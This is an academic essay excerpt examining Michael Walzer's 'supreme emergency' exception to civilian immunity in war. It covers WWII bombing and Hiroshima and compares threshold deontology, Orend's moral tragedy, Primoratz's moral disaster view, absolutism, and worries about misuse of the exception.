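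Walzer agrees that the deaths of several million people would be a great evil, and that extreme measures might be reasonable to prevent it. But he thinks it matters who would do the killing. Britain argued in 1940 that if it did not bomb cities, the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents. The United States argued in 1945 that if it did not use the atomic bomb, it would itself invade Japan and go on burning Japanese cities. A government can't justify an atrocity by pointing to the worse things it plans to do otherwise, because it can change its plans.

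Those plans followed from the American demand for unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than the Nazis, so it was enough to defeat them without overthrowing them. If overthrowing them meant killing many thousands of people, the United States should have settled for less. It owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation, and he calls using the bomb without one "a double crime".

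This argument has two weak points. People were still dying in the war in China, and Japan was responsible for many of those deaths, so the United States could not have stopped all the killing by ending its own attacks. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whose criticism Primoratz reports, also points out that Japanese atrocities were systematic and large-scale, which makes it odd to call Japan's conduct ordinary. Someone who accepts both points will think the danger was worse than Walzer allows. But the bombing would still fail the third condition, because Japan had already lost the war and the United States had not tried to negotiate.

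Many of the scientists who urged President Roosevelt to develop the atomic bomb did have the kind of fear that Walzer's definition requires. They were refugees from Europe, and they were afraid that Hitler would get a bomb first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress, but by then the work was nearly finished and politicians controlled the result. The bomb was used against Japan, which the scientists had not had in mind. Albert Einstein said later that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger."

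### The survival of a community

Nazism threatened many nations at once. Walzer asks whether a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would also be a supreme emergency. He answers yes, "though not without hesitation and worry", but finds it hard to explain why a nation may kill innocent people to survive when a person under attack may not. The number of lives at stake can't be the whole reason, because then a large nation would be allowed to kill more innocent people than a small one. His best suggestion in 1977 was that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable.

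He gives a fuller answer in his essay "Emergency Ethics", collected in *Arguing about War* (2004). He defines a supreme emergency there as an imminent threat to "our deepest values and our collective survival". Following Edmund Burke, he thinks of a political community as a bond between past, present and future generations. Its members inherit a way of life and expect to pass it on, so if the community is destroyed, they lose more than their own lives. In a passage that Primoratz quotes, Walzer calls this loss "greater than any we can imagine, except for the destruction of humanity itself".

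Many critics complain that Walzer puts communities above people. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, defends him by arguing that, for Walzer, a community matters only because it matters to its members, whose moral world and identity it shapes. This makes the doctrine less mysterious, but it weakens the argument for applying it when people would lose their country but survive, because unlike the victims of a massacre, they can sometimes build or join another community.

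In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer says that when our deepest values are at risk, "a certain kind of utilitarianism reimposes itself". The leader must then judge by consequences and do whatever will avert the disaster without causing a worse one. But the rule against killing the innocent stays in force, so a leader who overrides it is guilty of breaking it. Walzer admits that this sounds paradoxical, because a leader can be guilty of doing the right thing.

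### Dirty hands

He had worked out this idea of guilt earlier, in *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973), an essay about everyday politics. Walzer takes the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. One of Walzer's examples is a candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. Another is a new leader who has always condemned torture. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The bombs will explode within twenty-four hours, and a captured rebel probably knows where they are. The leader orders his men to torture the prisoner. Walzer thinks the leader does what he ought to do and also commits a moral crime.

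A utilitarian would say that the leader has nothing to feel guilty about, because the rule against torture is a useful guide and he had a good reason to depart from it. Some utilitarians add that guilt is still useful, because it makes leaders slow to break rules. Walzer replies that people feel guilty because they believe they have done wrong, so a leader who became convinced that he had done nothing wrong would probably stop feeling guilty, however useful his guilt was.

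He illustrates this with a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no one knows who fired a fatal shot. If a man believes the execution is right, the blanks spare him needless distress. But if he believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is consoled by the blanks, he can't have taken that belief seriously.

Walzer wants this guilt to have some public expression. Machiavelli taught leaders to do bad things for good results but did not say how they should feel afterwards. Max Weber's ideal politician suffers for what he does, but he does so in private and decides for himself how much is enough, so he may be a hypocrite. Walzer prefers the Catholic teaching that a specific crime requires a specific penance, after which the leader's hands are about as clean as human hands can be. It is unclear who would impose the penance on a head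 of government.

The nearest example he finds in the history of the bombing is Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris. As Walzer tells it, Harris did not receive a peerage after the war, as other well-known commanders did, and he left resentfully for Rhodesia. A plaque in Westminster Abbey listed the dead pilots of Fighter Command by name, but the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses, had no plaque. Walzer thinks that by withholding these honours the country went a small way toward reaffirming the rules it had broken.

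He concedes that this was unfair. Harris and his crews had done what their leaders wanted, and Churchill, who deserved a full share of the blame, never admitted that the bombing was wrong. Harris was also a poor example of dirty hands, because most of his raids came after the emergency had ended, when he and Churchill faced no dilemma and should have stopped. Walzer thinks Churchill should have told the country what wrongs it had committed to survive, and should have praised the crews' courage while insisting that no one could be proud of what they had done.

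Between 1973 and "Emergency Ethics", Walzer became much stricter about when leaders may dirty their hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his first examples fell far short of catastrophe, whereas the later essay permits dirty hands only when the community's continued existence is at stake. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the doctrine partly because its limits are so tight. That defence works only for the later version, because a government could use the 1973 essay to justify torture to stop a single bomb plot.

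### What must be under threat

Even the later version leaves some doubt about what has to be in danger. Primoratz finds four answers in Walzer's writings, and they give different verdicts on particular cases:

- Morality itself. In "Emergency Ethics" Walzer asks how we could stand by and watch "the destruction of the moral world". Primoratz finds the idea unintelligible, because prisoners and guards went on making moral judgements even in the Nazi and Soviet camps. If morality survived there, it would have survived a Nazi victory, so on this reading even the danger of 1940 was not great enough.
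- Many peoples. The danger is that an enemy will exterminate or enslave entire peoples. Europe in 1940 faced a danger of this kind.
- One people. The Tutsi of Rwanda faced extermination in 1994. Their case qualifies on this reading but not if many peoples must be in danger.
- The survival and freedom of a political community. If this means a state's independence, Kuwait qualifies, because Iraq annexed it in 1990. It does not qualify on the stricter readings, since Iraq was not trying to exterminate or enslave the Kuwaitis.

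The last reading is far too permissive. It would have allowed Kuwait to bomb Iraqi families if nothing else could have restored its independence, and many of history's conquered countries could have made the same claim. It also conflicts with Walzer's own view that ordinary defeat is not enough for a supreme emergency. Primoratz rejects it too, arguing that losing independence, though deplorable, does not destroy everything decent in people's lives. He also thinks extermination is worse than enslavement, because enslaved people can hope for freedom one day. He builds his own narrower theory on what remains of Walzer's definition.

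Nathanson argues that Britain did not face extermination or enslavement. If he is right, a British leader could not have defended the raids as saving the British people from either, and would have had to argue that Britain was the last obstacle to the murder and enslavement of *other* peoples. That was reasonable to believe in 1940, but it is a different argument from national survival.

### Rawls's version

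The American political philosopher John Rawls reached similar verdicts on the war. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) allows an exception to the limits on fighting only "in times of extreme crisis". He judges both the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima to be "very great wrongs". He also holds that a decent democracy fighting a just war should aim at a just and lasting peace, "especially" with its present enemy. This gives leaders a further reason to spare enemy civilians, whom they will have to live alongside after the war.

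In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls calls the exception the "supreme emergency exemption" and ties it to a kind of government. In Soderberg's account, *John Rawls on Just War*, Rawls lets democratic societies invoke the exemption against "outlaw states" because they have a right to protect themselves and their democratic principles. Walzer is concerned with the survival of a political community, whatever its form of government. A dictatorship whose people faced extermination could therefore appeal to Walzer's doctrine, but it is hard to see how it could appeal to Rawls's. A democracy facing conquest without massacre might have a better case under Rawls's version than under Walzer's. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether the idea should apply neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too. Rawls's version, at least as Soderberg presents it, is not neutral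 in this way.

Rawls dates Britain's emergency more cautiously than Walzer. He thinks it lasted at least from the fall of France until the Soviet Union had withstood the German attack of 1941, and he allows that it might have continued as late as Stalingrad. He is also more explicit about results, holding that Britain could properly have bombed German cities only if it was sure of achieving some substantial good. After the Butt Report, it would have been very hard for the government to be sure of that.

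## Justified, excused or still forbidden: what an emergency does to a moral rule

Walzer holds that a leader who bombs a city in a supreme emergency does the right thing and also commits a crime. Many of his critics think the same act can't be both. Some say the bombing is justified because the emergency overrides the rule against killing civilians, though they disagree about how bad the emergency has to be. Others say that the killing is still wrong and the emergency at most excuses it, or that the rule is absolute.

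### A threshold of a thousand lives

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore calls himself a threshold deontologist. Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, summarizes Moore's position as holding that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, if it would save enough people.

Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives saved for each innocent person killed. A terrorist has mined a dam above a valley and will blow it up unless the police shoot a certain bystander. If a thousand people live in the valley, the police may shoot her, in which case only she dies. If only 999 live there, the police must refuse, and all 999 drown.

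The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics asks why a threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. The idea of a constraint doesn't supply a number, and the philosopher Anthony Ellis argues that nothing could. Killing an innocent person is wrong in itself, whereas the case for killing her depends entirely on the consequences, and he thinks there is no common scale on which one could exactly balance the other.

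Alexander found a stranger problem just below the threshold at which killing an innocent person becomes permissible. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, 999 people are in danger in the valley, and a police officer sees a hitchhiker on the road outside. If the officer drives him into the valley, a thousand people are in danger and the police may shoot the bystander. Everyone in the valley then survives, including the hitchhiker. The officer has made a forbidden killing permissible by putting one more innocent person at risk. By the same logic, a government just short of a supreme emergency would have a reason to make its own position worse.

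A threshold deontologist can answer that people may not justify an act by a danger they created for that purpose. Someone who starts a fight in order to kill his opponent can't then plead self-defence, and the officer can't count the hitchhiker towards the threshold. This answer doesn't apply if the hitchhiker wanders into the valley by himself. The 999 residents are then saved only because he happens to be in danger too, which is odd, but any threshold will produce results like this.

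Another reply is that the threshold is vague, just as heaps of sand exist even though no particular grain turns a pile into a heap. The threshold might be a band, so that shooting the bystander is wrong if it would save fewer than five hundred people, required if it would save more than five thousand, and optional in between. This fits most people's uncertainty about the cases in the middle. The band has edges too, and a change in the rule between 499 and 500 is as hard to explain as one between 999 and 1,000. But a vague threshold can still give clear answers in cases far from the edges.

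Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, responds to Alexander's objection that thresholds are foreign to deontology and were added only to save it from embarrassing counterexamples. He answers that the more stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. If the duty not to kill is stronger when ten people need rescuing, and the duty to rescue is stronger when ten million do, the threshold is just the point where the duty to rescue becomes the stronger one. Any theory with duties of different strengths will have such points. This seems to be the best of the replies because it explains why there is a threshold, although it doesn't say where it lies.

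### Counting above the threshold

A threshold deontologist also has to say how to reason once the threshold has been passed. Suppose that shooting one bystander would save 5,000 people and shooting a second would save another 500. Together the two deaths would save 5,500 people, or 2,750 per death, which is well above the threshold. But the second death would save only 500, which is below it. If each killing has to meet the threshold separately, the police may shoot only the first bystander.

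Whether the threshold is a ratio or a total matters even more. If it is a total of a thousand lives, the constraint no longer applies once a thousand people are in danger, and the police would be allowed to shoot 999 people to save a thousand. Walzer's doctrine is closer to this permissive version, because once the emergency begins, only usefulness and proportionality limit what a leader may do.

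A strict ratio avoids that result but invites the charge that it is consequentialism in disguise. A consequentialist who counted each death she caused as equal to a thousand deaths she failed to prevent would reach the same verdicts about the dam. The Stanford entry says this may hold for any view on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes much more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. (Philosophers call this a "sliding scale" too, but it has nothing to do with the one Walzer rejects, which depends on how just a side's cause is.)

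The two views still differ about what the police owe afterwards. On the threshold view, the duty not to kill the bystander is outweighed by a stronger duty but still exists. The police have therefore wronged her, and they owe her family an apology and compensation even if they had to shoot. A consequentialist would say they should apologise only if it did some good.

Supreme emergency may just be this kind of reasoning on a large scale. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that the rules for justifying widespread violations of rights are already well understood, and that supreme emergency is an important example that needs no new ones. He describes the argument as one about a state's different duties, a specific duty to protect its own people and only a general duty to everyone else.

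But Walzer's exception, unlike the rule about the dam, is usually understood to allow killing more innocent people than are saved. In *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Benbaji imagines a small, decent community that a large, evil state is about to exterminate and that can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction. Under the exception, a community of 100,000 could kill 200,000 foreign civilians to save itself. That is half a life saved for each person killed, which would fail any threshold that counted lives.

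So Walzer's threshold has to be a *kind* of loss rather than an amount. He then doesn't need to explain why the threshold would fall at 1,000 rather than 999, but he must accept that the survival of a community counts for more than the lives of its members.

### Tragedy and duress

The philosopher Brian Orend thinks Walzer's account is muddled because it gives leaders a right to do wrong. He holds that killing innocent civilians is wrong however desperate the situation, but that it is also wrong for a government to stand by while an enemy slaughters its people. Leaders in a supreme emergency therefore do wrong whatever they choose, which Orend calls a "moral tragedy".

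Colaner, in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, explains that Orend considers supreme emergencies from the perspective of prudence as well as morality. Prudentially, a supreme emergency is a struggle for survival. Since morality condemns both options, the leaders will choose the one that lets their people live. Orend thinks the choice is still wrong, but that we may excuse it because the leaders made it under extreme duress.

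He supports this with an example that Primoratz quotes at length. A man is trying to murder B, and B saves himself by using an innocent bystander as a shield. At first we think B is "a selfish and despicable coward". But if we learn how frightened he was, we may decide he acted more from animal instinct than from choice. We would still think he did something terrible to the bystander, but we might not want to punish him. Orend says the same about countries facing destruction: "The animal instincts are going to kick in".

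Primoratz replies that governments don't make decisions in this way. Ministers and generals meet in committees to discuss a plan to kill thousands of civilians, and they have time to compare it with the alternatives. If one of them panicked, the others would send him out of the room. Primoratz accepts that a soldier in battle may panic and kill civilians to save his own life, and that leaders might conceivably face something similar in a sudden nuclear crisis. But he thinks this hardly ever happens.

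The history of the British bombing supports his view. B had a few seconds to grab the bystander, whereas the government changed its orders in stages over almost two years and made civilian morale the main target six months after the Butt Report. Churchill may have been afraid in 1940, but his memoranda from that year are clear and carefully argued.

Part of Orend's view survives this criticism. If both options really are wrong, even a calm leader can't avoid doing wrong, and it seems unfair to blame her as much as someone who had an innocent alternative. This excuse doesn't depend on terror, but it does depend on the two wrongs being roughly equal. Primoratz thinks that in most moral conflicts one option is less wrong than the other, and that a leader ought to take it. If killing the civilians is the lesser wrong, the leader is justified and needs no excuse, but if it is the greater wrong,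 she should have chosen the other option.

There is also a long-standing objection to the idea that every option in a situation can be wrong. Kant thought that duties could not conflict, and the Stanford entry says that a morality that required someone both to do something and not to do it would be "a kind of cruel joke on the human race". Bernard Williams avoided the conflict by saying that some horrors are beyond morality, and that in such cases we just act. The entry says this is unsatisfying too, because people most need moral guidance when the choice is terrible.

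Colaner worries that Orend concedes too much to people who reject rules in war altogether. The American Civil War general William Sherman said that war is hell, by which he meant that those who start a war are to blame for everything in it, and that soldiers resisting them can do no wrong if they bring victory closer. If morality condemns every option, leaders can only ask how to win, which Sherman thought was the only question in war. Colaner thinks the same objection applies to Walzer, who tells leaders both to respect the rule and to break it.

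Colaner would replace the exception with a principle of minimal force, under which a country fighting for a just cause must always use the least force that will achieve victory. This removes the paradox, but the principle would need a further limit to stop a government from bombing a city whenever it believed that would be less bloody than an invasion, as Truman's advisers did about Hiroshima.

### Extermination and expulsion

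Primoratz agrees with Walzer that an emergency can justify killing civilians, but he allows it in far fewer cases. He calls his version the "moral disaster" view. A moral disaster is either the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. Neither the loss of a state's independence nor the enslavement of a people counts.

He includes expulsion because he thinks a people needs a homeland to keep up its traditions and institutions. Driving a people out therefore ends its common life almost as effectively as killing its members. Because his view protects peoples rather than states, it also avoids the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's complaint that Walzer gives states a licence he denies to everyone else.

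Primoratz gives two reasons why a people should be allowed to do what B may not do to the bystander. He thinks the murder of a whole people is a far greater wrong than the murder of one person, and he shares Walzer's view of what people lose when their community is destroyed.

Primoratz is also much stricter than Walzer about evidence. In his view, Walzer's wager takes seriously the horror of the threat but not the horror of the response. He argues that, however desperate the situation, a leader must not attack without very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will. This standard helps explain why he condemns the British bombing outright. The Nazis were trying to exterminate whole peoples, but nobody had strong evidence in 1940 that bombing German cities would stop them.

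Primoratz also rejects the idea of dirty hands. He thinks a leader who kills civilians to prevent a moral disaster has faced a conflict between two moral requirements and followed the weightier one. She should regret what others suffered, but she has done what she ought to do, all things considered. This account is simpler than Walzer's, but some people will think regret is too mild a response from someone who has ordered the deaths of children.

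His list of disasters is hard to defend. He leaves out enslavement partly because it can be reversed, but so can expulsion. Stalin deported the Chechens from the Caucasus in 1944, and many of the survivors returned in the late 1950s. If a loss must be permanent to count, he should leave out expulsion too and keep only extermination.

A people facing extermination will almost never pass the evidence test. It would need strong proof that killing enemy civilians would save it, which is hard to get because such attacks work, if at all, by changing the minds of the people trying to destroy it. In practice, Primoratz's view may therefore forbid nearly everything that absolutism forbids. He might welcome this, since he describes deliberately killing civilians as "almost absolutely wrong". But a government looking for permission could still exaggerate its evidence to claim the exception.

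The philosopher Christopher Toner instead reads the exception as requiring a threat to the institution of morality. Primoratz's objection that morality survived even in the camps is weaker against this version, because an institution is easier to destroy than a capacity for moral judgement. People might keep their private sense of right and wrong but lose any shared practice of holding one another to it.

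But this reading excludes cases that seem at least as strong as Britain's. If a single people faced extermination, the rest of the world could still condemn and punish murder, so the institution would survive and the victims could not appeal to the exception. It would also be strange to kill a great many innocent people to defend an institution whose central rule is not to kill the innocent.

### The charge that Walzer contradicts himself

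Other critics reject any exception. Coady does so because he sees no good reason to reserve the exception for states, and Nathanson because he fears people would stretch it. Bellamy thinks the exception is inconsistent with the rest of Walzer's theory.

Walzer says that nobody may make war on a person who has not lost the right to life and liberty "through some act of his own". A child in Cologne has done nothing to lose that right, and this is still true when the German army is winning and Britain's position becomes desperate. Bellamy concludes that her right is really a privilege, which her country's enemies can withdraw because of what other people have done. In his view, Walzer rejects utilitarianism for ordinary wars but relies on it in the case that matters most.

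Walzer can answer that the child keeps her right and the raid violates it. Primoratz adds that a theory can consider consequences without being utilitarian, since utilitarians hold that *only* consequences count. Lund also rejects the charge of inconsistency, arguing that the exception fits Walzer's ethical pluralism and the value he places on political community. These replies seem sufficient, because it is consistent to say that rights are extremely strong but have a limit.

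Still, Bellamy has found a gap in Walzer's theory of rights, which explains why killing the child is wrong but not why the wrong is sometimes worth doing. If her parents asked why her right gives way now, when it didn't a year earlier, Walzer could answer only by pointing to other people and the value of communities.

### Accepting more deaths as a side effect

Bellamy would keep the ban on deliberately killing civilians when a country is in mortal danger, but relax the limits on killing them as a side effect. The worse the threat, the more side-effect deaths proportionality allows, provided that the attack has an important military target and the deaths are not the means to victory.

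He gives several examples of what this would permit:

- Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though more of their bombs would then miss and kill civilians.
- Commanders could make up for the poor aim by sending more aircraft and dropping more bombs.
- Soldiers would not have to check an area for civilians before firing, and could treat doubtful cases as enemy fighters.
- An army might even use small nuclear weapons against concentrations of enemy troops.

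Bellamy's proposal would rule out burning city centres and using weapons of mass destruction on populated areas. But it drops Walzer's requirement that soldiers accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. It also conflicts with the law that Bellamy relies on elsewhere. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt, which is the opposite of what he proposes.

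Bellamy admits he can't prove his rules would save lives overall. He thinks they probably would, because they would prevent the most reckless bombing and the cycle of revenge that follows attacks on cities. He also hopes a rule without exceptions would be harder for terrorists and armies to undermine.

Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, challenges the distinction between intended and foreseen killing on which this alternative depends. Neu argues that people who have moral reasons to do something they know will kill the innocent are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths. In Neu's view, Walzer was therefore wrong to reserve the idea, and the guilt that goes with it, for deliberate killing. Neu takes no position on whether war can ever be right, and argues only that if supreme emergencies exist, every situation in which a country may justly go to war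 ought to be one.

This is awkward for Bellamy. A commander who doubles the number of bombers over a tank factory, knowing that hundreds more people will die in the streets around it, seems almost as guilty as one who aims at the streets. Some philosophers go further and deny any real difference between intending a death and being certain that one's action will cause it. They also complain that the distinction invites evasion, because a government that wants to hit a residential district can usually find a railway junction in the middle of it to aim at, as British planners did in July 1941.

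Neu clearly intends the argument to make ordinary war harder to justify, because every foreseen death would have to meet a standard close to Walzer's. However, the argument could also make deliberate killing seem less exceptional, because countries already accept so many other deaths, and a government under pressure to act quickly might prefer that reading.

### A defence of absolutism

Critics have long said that absolutists would do justice even if the heavens fell. Primoratz quotes Hegel's warning that doing justice should not end in the destruction of the world. One reply is that the rule forbids very little, since it rules out only killing innocent people on purpose. In the virus case, it would allow the government to send commandos into the laboratory, bribe the scientists, cut off their electricity or warn the world. If bombs could reach the laboratory, an absolutist who accepts double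 effect could even allow a raid that killed the four hundred people living above it.

Absolutists can also point out that if the laboratory's staff release the virus, the staff will have killed everyone. The government will have failed to stop them, which is terrible but not murder. That is true, though many people think that letting others die can be nearly as bad as killing them. Augustine, whom Bellamy cites, held that failing to protect the innocent when one could was as great a crime as attacking them.

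Bellamy accepts that Churchill would have betrayed the British people if he had risked defeat just to keep his conscience clean. Bellamy can say this and remain an absolutist only because he believes a leader always has a better option. A thorough absolutist would have to forbid the killing even if the leader had no better option.

Absolutists need not be preoccupied with their own innocence, as critics often suspect they are. On a rights-based version of the view, the rule exists for the sake of the bystander below the dam, who has a right not to be used for other people's benefit without her consent. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that many people see something narcissistic in a morality that tells each of us to avoid doing wrong while the world gets much worse, but this version is concerned with the bystander. Nothing about her changes when the thousandth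 resident arrives in the valley, so the absolutist asks why using her would be acceptable now if it was wrong when it would have saved 999 people. Threshold deontologists have no good answer to this, and it is probably the strongest argument for absolutism.

Another common objection is that an absolute rule would paralyse people, since almost anything we do carries some small risk of wronging someone. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, considers an act that would save many lives but has a 1 per cent chance of violating a constraint. He finds it very implausible that we should refuse on that ground alone. He argues that constraints forbid us to set our will against a basic good such as an innocent person's life, which we do when we knowingly kill the innocent but not when we take a small risk.

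This makes absolutism easier to live with, but it brings back the problem of the threshold. If a 1 per cent risk is acceptable and near certainty is not, there must be some level in between at which the agent's will turns against the victim's life. Absolutists who accuse their opponents of drawing arbitrary lines therefore face the same objection. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. Two independent acts that each carry a 4 per cent risk are permissible taken separately, but a plan to do both is not, because it carries a risk of nearly 8 per cent.

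The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe refused to argue about such cases. She thought a moral person would never even consider killing the innocent to avert a disaster. The Stanford entry treats this as a roundabout statement of absolutism by someone impatient with the question. Refusing to consider such killing is reasonable for an individual, but a government has to plan for disasters, and its citizens may want to know what it would do.

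### What absolutism costs

Respecting the rule in the virus case means that everyone dies, and the residents of the town live only a little longer than they otherwise would. Some deontologists make an exception when the victim would soon die anyway. Their standard example is a lifeboat whose passengers will all starve unless they kill and eat one of them. But an absolutist who objects to *using* people can't accept this exception, since the passengers use the person they eat. For her, the rule holds in both the lifeboat and the virus case.

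Primoratz asks what we could say to a people that faced extermination and had no lawful way to defend itself. An absolutist has to tell that people's leaders to let their own children die rather than kill the enemy's. Someone who accepts their own death rather than kill an innocent person may deserve admiration, but the leaders would be accepting death on behalf of millions of others, many too young to have agreed to it.

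Absolutism is most convincing where governments can't be sure that the catastrophe is coming or that killing civilians would prevent it, which covers every case from the Second World War. When a philosopher simply stipulates that both are certain and the whole species will die, the cost is very hard to accept. For the raid on the town, the four answers come out as follows:

| Answer | May the government bomb the town? | Reason |
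|---|---|---|
| Threshold deontology | Yes | The raid would save about twenty million people for each person it killed. |
| Orend's moral tragedy | No, but we might excuse it | Both options are wrong. The excuse is weaker if ministers had time to think. |
| Primoratz's moral disaster | Only with very strong evidence | Extinction would exterminate every people, but the advisers' belief that the staff would give up may not be enough. |
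| Absolutism | No | The government would be killing the residents as a means to influence the staff. |

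## Whether the exception licenses unlimited violence

Anyone who rejects absolutism has to explain what will keep the exception narrow. Critics of Walzer's doctrine doubt that anything can. They say that its definition of an emergency is too vague, that enemies can invoke it too, that an emergency can last for decades, and that once one begins, nothing limits how many civilians a leader may kill. People often treat these complaints as one, but they need separate answers, because a doctrine isn't at fault every time a frightened or dishonest leader misuses it.

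### A definition that fits any frightened people

Nathanson objects mainly that Walzer's idea of supreme emergency is vague. According to Primoratz, Nathanson finds two versions of the idea in Walzer. In the broad, emotional version, an emergency is a threat to civilisation, or to "everything decent in our lives", and we recognise it by the horror we feel. The narrow, factual version covers only a threat to exterminate or enslave a people.

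The broad idea fits too many cases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, many Americans felt that their civilisation was under threat and that any means of preventing another attack was justified. But al-Qaeda had no way of conquering the United States or exterminating its people. Nathanson adds that Bin Laden's supporters probably saw America and Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their own lives. People who have lived for years under a brutal government could say the same. A test based on horror could also count the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities as an emergency for its victims, since survivors' accounts of it are horrifying too.

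The narrow idea excludes most of these cases, but Nathanson rejects it as well. He says it doesn't fit Britain in 1940, and that people facing a lesser disaster would refuse to accept it. Primoratz agrees that the broad idea is useless, but he isn't troubled by either objection to the narrow one. If Britain doesn't fit the definition, he argues, it was a bad example. People who claim an exception they don't qualify for are misapplying the rule, as people can with any moral rule.

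Walzer, in *Michael Walzer Responds*, gives much the same answer to Laurie Calhoun, who complained that leaders can use the language of just war theory to rationalise all sorts of bad behaviour. He agrees, but thinks this is true of all moral language. Saddam Hussein's propagandists appealed to civilian immunity during the Gulf War, and so did people with good reason to criticise the American bombing of Iraq's infrastructure. Walzer concludes that such misuse is "an argument for critical use, not for no use".

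That is a good enough answer to the September 11 example, since anyone who applied the narrow definition could see that the United States didn't meet it. It is a weaker answer to an example from Bellamy, who argues that Bosnian Serbs in the 1990s had every reason, from their own perspective, to believe that defeat would lead to massacre and forced expulsion. He thinks the belief was misplaced and does not find the resulting argument very plausible, but he says that Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. Massacre and expulsion are not vague terms, and expulsion is on Primoratz's short list of moral disasters. A sharper definition would not have stopped Serb leaders from making this claim, because their mistake was about the facts.

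Walzer's other conditions more easily rule out a Bosnian Serb appeal to supreme emergency. For most of the war the Bosnian Serbs held about two thirds of the country and most of the heavy weapons, so they were not close to defeat and could have negotiated. When their forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, the killing did not protect any Serb from expulsion.

Lund calls the doctrine "tightly cabined" because it applies only to a nation fighting a just war, and only to attacks that are genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Bellamy, however, describes the realist view that any political leader can construct a plausible case for being in a supreme emergency, and he thinks the exception could become so broad that civilian immunity would offer little protection. They can both be right, since Lund is describing what the doctrine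 permits and Bellamy is worried about how leaders will use it.

### The slippery slope

Nathanson thinks the risk of misuse is a reason to have no exception at all. Once people accept one departure from civilian immunity, he argues, they will accept others that Walzer himself would condemn. Primoratz replies that slippery slope arguments like this get weaker as the harm from keeping the rule grows. He imagines telling a people on the verge of extermination that they meet every condition for the exception but must not use it, because somebody else might abuse the precedent. He thinks they would hardly find this a good reason to let their enemies destroy them.

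He is right about that people, but in his example we already know their emergency is real. We have to decide whether to accept an exception before we know which future claims will be true. Suppose leaders invoke it ten times in a century and kill 50,000 civilians each time, but only one of the ten emergencies is real. If the killing in that one case saves a people of two million, 500,000 civilians die under the exception and two million people are saved. If leaders invoke it a hundred times and still only one emergency is real, five million civilians die to save the same two million people.

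These figures are invented, and they probably make the exception look worse than it is. Many leaders who claim an emergency would have killed the civilians anyway. Bellamy notes that the Hutu killers in Rwanda also said they were protecting their nation's security, but they were very unlikely to have stopped even if philosophers had agreed that civilian immunity was absolute. We should blame the exception only for deaths that would not have happened without it. Even so, the calculation shows why someone could accept Primoratz's verdict on the doomed people and still prefer a rule with no exceptions.

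The Oxford political philosopher Henry Shue gives a further reason for a simple rule, which Parsons and Wilson (2020) summarise in *Walzer and War*. Philosophers are tempted to improve a rule by adding exceptions, such as telling soldiers never to target civilians *unless* those civilians are morally liable for an unjust war. Shue accepts that the more complex rule is better in principle, but he thinks it is dangerous in practice because soldiers must apply it in combat, with poor information and under extreme stress. He argues that they can follow a rule without exceptions much more reliably.

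A cabinet has more time and better information than a soldier under fire, so Shue's argument applies to it less strongly. However, ministers often have more reason to persuade themselves that a plan they already favour is the only one left. One way to guard against this is to keep the law absolute and leave any exception to a leader's conscience. A leader who broke the law would then risk a trial and so have a strong reason to make sure the emergency was real, though heads of government seldom expect to face a court. This arrangement fits Walzer's view that such a leader remains guilty.

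### When both sides fear destruction

Even if leaders apply the exception carefully and honestly, both sides in a war may be able to invoke it. Walzer holds that the ordinary rules of war bind both sides equally, regardless of which has the just cause. If the exception works in the same way, an aggressor whose own people come to face extermination may kill civilians too. For example, if the Soviet Union had really intended to exterminate the Germans in early 1945, the Nazi government could have claimed the same permission that Walzer gives to Britain.

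On Lund's account, only a nation fighting a just war may use the exception, which would rule out the Nazis. But then what an army may do to civilians depends partly on its cause, which is close to the sliding scale that Walzer rejects. He objects that the sliding scale helps not only soldiers whose cause is just but also "soldiers who believe that their cause is just", and lets them justify terrible acts to themselves. Most armies believe their cause is just, so the objection also applies to an exception reserved for the just side.

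Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, points out that the British bombing before 1942 fits Walzer's definition of terrorism, the indiscriminate killing of civilians for a political goal. Walzer condemns terrorism categorically, so if Britain's raids were an exception, he has to explain why attacks by Britain's enemies can't be exceptions too.

Waldron considers this kind of neutral application in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*. As Parsons and Wilson describe the chapter, he tries reading the doctrine as law, as moral analysis, as a claim about the value of communities, and as an account of the special duties of politicians. He sees some merit in each reading but is satisfied with none. In his view, Walzer is thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that normally make restraint workable are gone. He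 does not think Walzer is proposing to change the laws of war.

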